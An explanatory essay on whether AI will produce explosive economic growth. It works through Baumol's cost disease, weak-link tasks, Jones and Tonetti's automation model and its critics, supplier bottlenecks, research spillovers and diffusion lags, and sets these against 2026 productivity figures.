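An industrial explosion would require AI and robots to do practically all work. If they transform some sectors and barely affect others, economic growth depends on how the fast and slow sectors combine. A sector can keep improving very quickly and still contribute less and less to overall growth.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen pointed out that four musicians take as long to play a string quartet as they did when the composer wrote it. Factory workers had meanwhile become far more productive and earned much higher wages. Orchestras had to raise pay too, or lose their players to better-paid work, so concerts became more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of costs to rise in sectors where productivity stagnates.

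Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and at first each can produce either one unit of goods or one unit of care a year. People always want equal amounts of the two. Productivity in goods rises by 10 per cent a year, while productivity in care never changes.

| Year | Workers in care | Units of each produced | Price of care relative to goods | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 4.8% |
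| 10 | 72 | 72 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 87 | 87 | 6.7 | 1.2% |
| 30 | 95 | 95 | 17 | 0.5% |

By year 30, about five workers make all the goods. Their productivity is still rising by 10 per cent a year, but the economy grows by only 0.5 per cent because almost everyone now works in care. Total output can never quite double. But nobody is worse off. People have nearly twice as much of both goods and care, and care looks expensive only because goods have become so cheap.

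The fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of zero. With an elasticity of one, people would keep spending half their income on each, and the economy would continue to grow by almost 5 per cent a year. With an elasticity above one, they would spend a growing share of their income on goods, and growth would rise toward 10 per cent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not set the pace. This is true in year 0 of the example, when half the economy stands still and the whole still grows by 4.8 per cent. But output growth is an average weighted by spending, and the weights shift toward the slow sector if the elasticity is below one. Their forecast is about technology, where one can choose fixed weights, and output would not necessarily grow as fast.

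Computers seem to have followed the same path as the goods in the example. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. The price of computing fell faster than people found new uses for it. The paper's data come from a 2024 release and so miss much of the recent boom in data centres.

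A technology can matter just as much to people even as its share of income shrinks. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, suggests that better health could matter more than AI's effect on economic growth. A cheap pill that added ten healthy years to the average life would be worth a great deal to patients but might add little to GDP.

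### When one task becomes unlimited

Christopher Tonetti's co-author is Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, not the Benjamin Jones who built the model of research tasks described earlier. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he uses the term "weak links" for essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit the output of the whole economy. He expects automation to speed up growth, but thinks the large gains will come only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

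Suppose AI makes the output of one group of tasks unlimited and nothing else changes. The economy's output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is one, and unlimited software raises output by 1/0.98, or about 2 per cent. The table gives the increase in output for larger groups of tasks and other elasticities.

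| Tasks with unlimited output | Share of GDP | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labour | One-third | 19% | 50% | 240% |
| All labour | Two-thirds | 60% | 200% | 2,600% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, because an analysis of many studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about that level. At that elasticity, even free and unlimited cognitive work would make the country only 19 per cent richer.

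That figure is probably too low, because the formula leaves out what the displaced workers might do next. If they all moved into physical work, and were as good at it as the people already there, physical labour would double and output would rise by about 48 per cent. Output would rise further as owners invested some of the extra income in more machines.

The 2 per cent figure for software measures what would happen if today's software tasks became free. But AI software can also take over other tasks, such as preparing tax returns or reading scans, and each task it takes over adds to s. The formula is therefore good evidence that cheap code alone would not make a country rich, and much weaker evidence about AI that can do most office jobs.

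Charles Jones points out that weak links may bring harm sooner than benefits. An attacker who disables one essential service can do damage far out of proportion to its share of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited output from a sector that makes up 2 per cent of GDP would raise total output by less than 1 per cent. Losing 90 per cent of that sector's output would cut the total by about half, if nobody could find a substitute.

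### How much past growth came from automation

Before trying to forecast automation's effects, Jones and Tonetti wanted to know how much it had already contributed to growth. In their model, either people or machines do each task, and a firm automates a task by switching it from people to machines. To use the model, they needed the share of tasks that machines had done at different times, which no official statistics record.

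Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature. For each sector, it listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated, roughly decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one. Averaging the answers for American private business, they found that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. The share left to people therefore fell from 67 to 19 per cent, or by about 1.7 per cent a year. In the computer industry, that share fell by 4.2 per cent a year.

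A firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so at that moment it saves nothing. The benefit comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly does not. Jones and Tonetti write the growth of TFP as

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of workers)

The baseline combines workers' improvement at given tasks with any progress unrelated to machines. The estimate starts from labour's contribution to productivity, which grew by 2.3 per cent a year. Automation raises this figure even if workers get no better at any task, because the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, this effect is 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 per cent a year. That is slightly more than the total growth, so the baseline is about −0.1 per cent a year.

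Nearly all of the actual TFP growth of 1.2 per cent a year must then have come from machines. Capital's share of income averaged 0.35, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of later TFP growth would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Machines would have become very good at a third of the work, but the remaining two-thirds would have limited total output.

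The weak point is ChatGPT's list of automated tasks. If it overestimates the rate of automation by a factor of two, the 3.6-point gap falls to 0.1 and most of the explanation no longer holds. Jones and Tonetti report this sensitivity and plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how consistent the answers are. Repetition would reveal random errors but not a shared bias, such as a tendency to overlook tasks that left few written records, so it would be worth having historians check at least one sector by hand.

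### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti forecast growth with a model in which automation speeds itself up. Higher output pays for more research, which produces better machines. Firms then automate more tasks, including research tasks, and output rises again. The tasks that people still do are weak links that slow this loop.

In one simulation, machines keep improving at the historical rate for private business, while in the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. The March 2026 draft describes its numbers as preliminary, and they have already changed. Jones's slides from May contain later figures, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued another version of the paper in November.

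In the March draft, if past patterns continue, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. By 2060, people are 13 per cent richer than they would be with constant growth. In the slides, the gain is 15 per cent and growth is about a tenth of a percentage point higher. Whether machines can eventually do every task makes no visible difference for the next 75 years.

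The computer-style simulation changed much more between the two versions.

| If all machines improve like computers | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13% |
| Income in 2040, compared with the old trend | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Income in 2050, compared with the old trend | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

In the March draft, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. If people must always do a few per cent of the tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 per cent a year.

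This simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 per cent, but the American economy did not grow like that in the early 2020s. It makes more sense to count the years from the start of such a boom. Growth would then approach 10 per cent after about 20 years and explode after about 40.

The March draft also gives a rough formula for the strength of the feedback:

Φ = (improvement of workers + automation rate/(1 − σ))/growth of total output

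If Φ (phi) is above one, growth explodes. With an automation rate of 4 per cent, as in computing, Φ is about 2. With the historical rate of 1.7 per cent, Jones and Tonetti put it at 0.95, just below one. When Φ is below one, growth eventually settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the population growth rate. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, a Φ of 0.95 therefore gives growth of 19 per cent a year in the very long run, even in the simulation meant to represent business as usual.

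That long-run figure is extremely sensitive to the estimated automation rate. If the true rate is half of what ChatGPT estimated, the rough formula gives a Φ of 0.57, and growth settles at 1.3 per cent. Provided that automation continues much as before, the forecast for the next few decades is much more robust than the one for the next few centuries.

### Whether automation has to be slow

Critics dispute that condition. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Charles Jones, expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in his fastest scenario. It argues that robots will match a typical worker at general labour by about 2030. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy rather than people, so it would no longer matter how well other tasks can make up for slow human ones.

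A short calculation shows how large this disagreement is. ChatGPT estimated that people still did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023. To reduce that to 1 per cent within ten years, firms would have to automate about a quarter of the remaining tasks every year, about 15 times the historical rate. At the historical rate, the same reduction would take over 170 years, though the rate rises over time in the simulations.

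Jones and Tonetti derive the future rate of automation from how fast research improves machines, rather than assuming it. But they choose the numbers behind it to match the past, so the critics are right that the model could not predict a sudden change in what machines can do. The evidence for such a change, however, comes mostly from work on computers. The blog post extends it to physical tasks based on some promising results with dexterous robots. Charles Jones answers with self-driving cars, which were still spreading slowly more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005. He also mentions radiologists. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training them, but there are now more of them, with higher pay, because reading scans is only part of the job.

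*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticizes the model for assuming that each new idea improves machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back, because solving that problem would be the most profitable. If nurses became the scarcest and most expensive part of the economy, the reward for inventing a nursing robot would be huge. The essay also notes that the model cannot represent AI improving itself, because it treats ideas about AI like any other ideas. Adding these two effects to the model would probably make growth faster, but how much faster is unclear, since a large reward does not guarantee that anyone can build the robot.

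*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives the speed of automation from a model instead of fitting it to history. In the model, machines learn new tasks from data that the economy produces as it runs. Even if they eventually learn every task, the share of tasks left to people shrinks more and more slowly. This share follows a power law, so if it halves between year 10 and year 20, it takes until year 40 to halve again and until year 80 to halve once more. Despite this slowdown, growth can in theory still become explosive once owners reinvest in more capital.

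Other economists accept most of the optimists' claims about AI but still expect moderate growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline, which would double the economy every 14 to 18 years, compared with every 35 years at the historical 2 per cent.

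American income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electricity, antibiotics and the internet. Charles Jones suggests that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI might just do the same. He considers this possible but pessimistic. *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of his essay, includes a note that Jones joined Anthropic as a paid employee on 30 June 2026, after finishing the article. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in their starting beliefs, which a 150-year trend can strongly influence.

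### Slow suppliers

Slow sectors have held back growth by taking up a larger share of the economy, but they can also slow progress inside the fast sectors. An electric car depends on its battery, motors, chips, software and steel. If the software improves tenfold and the battery does not improve, the carmaker can add better route planning but cannot make the car go much farther.

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson looked for this effect in their 2023 paper *Bottlenecks*. They combined records of what American industries buy from each other with data on productivity and patents. They found that an industry's productivity grew more slowly when its suppliers' productivity grew unevenly. The same was true of innovation. So if two industries' suppliers made the same average progress, the industry whose suppliers advanced more evenly would tend to do better.

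They estimate that productivity in American manufacturing would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if progress had stayed as even across industries as it was between 1977 and 1987. Progress became much more uneven after the 1980s, partly because electronics and computing advanced faster than the rest. The estimate rests on a statistical association, and something else may have both slowed industries down and made progress among their suppliers more uneven. Still, it is some of the most relevant evidence available, because an AI boom that transformed software but not construction would make progress more uneven than ever.

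Unevenness is also a problem for the averaging argument if it slows progress in itself. One field advancing at 20 times its normal pace while another stands still would then produce less overall progress than two fields each advancing at 10 times, even though the average speedup is the same.

The AI boom has already run into supply bottlenecks. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that prices had risen in industries that supply data centres directly, such as memory chips. Higher prices give suppliers a reason to expand, so this kind of bottleneck may ease within a few years. Slow innovation is harder to fix with money, because a supplier can't develop a better battery just by buying more machines.

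### Discoveries that spread between fields

The links between industries can also speed things up. Better chips help AI researchers, and better AI helps engineers to design chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network in which discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive. They show that such spillovers can produce explosive growth. An earlier version of their paper had the title *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*

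An example shows how this can happen even if no field could explode by itself. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software leads, through better research tools, to a further 0.6 per cent improvement in software. That leads to another 0.36 per cent, and so on. The improvements gradually fade out, adding up to 2.5 per cent in total. Chips behave the same way.

Now suppose that each 1 per cent improvement in either field also leads to a 0.5 per cent improvement in the other. If both improve by 1 per cent, each gains 0.6 per cent from its own progress and 0.5 per cent from the other's, or 1.1 per cent in total. In the next round, each gains 1.21 per cent. Every round is larger than the one before, so progress accelerates.

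Acceleration requires spillovers in both directions. If software helps chips but chips don't help software, the software improvements fade as before, and those in chips eventually fade too. If the two spillovers have different strengths, the loop accelerates when their product is more than 0.16, the square of the 0.4 by which each field falls short on its own. A strong spillover in one direction can therefore make up for a weak one in the other.

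Whether bottlenecks or spillovers dominate depends on which fields are slow. Medicine could stay slow without stopping a feedback loop between software and chips, because neither needs new drugs. Slow progress in chip factories would weaken the loop directly. Progress can therefore be very rapid in a cluster of fields while the rest of the economy goes on as before, and the cost disease would then limit how much that cluster added to GDP. For growth to explode across the whole economy, the loop has to reach the sectors where most people work and most money is spent.

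### Years between invention and use

Even in sectors that AI could transform, firms need time to adopt it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of factory electrification. Electricity had no clear effect on productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor, kept everything else and gained very little. Larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building and new ways to organise the staff.

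Such delays are common. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries for *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, and it should be even shorter for AI that runs on computers people already own. But new batteries, materials and medical devices would still have to spread through factories, builders and hospitals.

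Suppose AI produces a century of technological progress in a decade. At 1.25 per cent a year, a century of progress multiplies TFP by about 3.5. How fast the economy grows depends on how long firms take to put the new technology to use.

| Years until the economy has absorbed the progress | Average TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 6.3% |
| 30 | 4.2% |
| 50 | 2.5% |

If it takes 30 years, TFP growth averages about 4 per cent. So someone could expect a century of discoveries within a decade and also accept an economic forecast like Moll and Imas's. The two sides often seem to disagree more than they do because one is describing the pace of laboratory discoveries and the other GDP.

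Past lags may not be a good guide if AI can also do the reorganising. An AI system might plan a factory's new layout, retrain the staff and redo the accounts, none of which electric motors could do. New companies could also use AI from the start and take customers from slower competitors, although this works better in advertising than in hospitals or power grids.

### Why the 2026 figures settle little

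About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That growth rate is near the bottom of its range over the past two years.

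These numbers seem to count against an immediate boom, but they are very weak evidence about the longer-term dispute. The survey counts a firm that uses a chatbot for its newsletter in the same way as one that has rebuilt its business around AI agents. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Suppose the quarter of firms that do use it produce a quarter of all output and have become 5 per cent more productive. Total productivity would then be 1.25 per cent higher, or about 0.4 percentage points a year over three years. That is easy to miss because productivity growth varies by more than that for ordinary reasons.

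Forecasts for the next decade are often no larger. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two that use the same formula, in which the gain depends on the share of the economy's work that AI affects and the average saving on that work. AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth with Acemoglu's inputs, and about 0.7 points with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. One year's growth figure of 2.1 per cent is consistent with either forecast, because nobody knows exactly what growth would have been without AI.

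Output per hour is also a poor measure of technology. It rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker, even if the equipment is no better, and it can fall while staff learn new systems that will raise output later. Carollo and colleagues think that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI.

Both sides would have predicted something like these figures. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation in which past patterns continue, growth has hardly changed by 2026. Critics who predict explosive growth expect it after robots can do general physical work, which robots cannot yet do. The only forecast that already looks wrong is the one in which the whole economy started to behave like computing in 2020.

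Faster productivity growth in construction, care and other sectors where productivity has grown slowly for decades would be much stronger evidence of economy-wide acceleration than a productivity boom among software companies. The weak-link model also predicts rapid progress in some sectors, so a software boom would not rule that model out.
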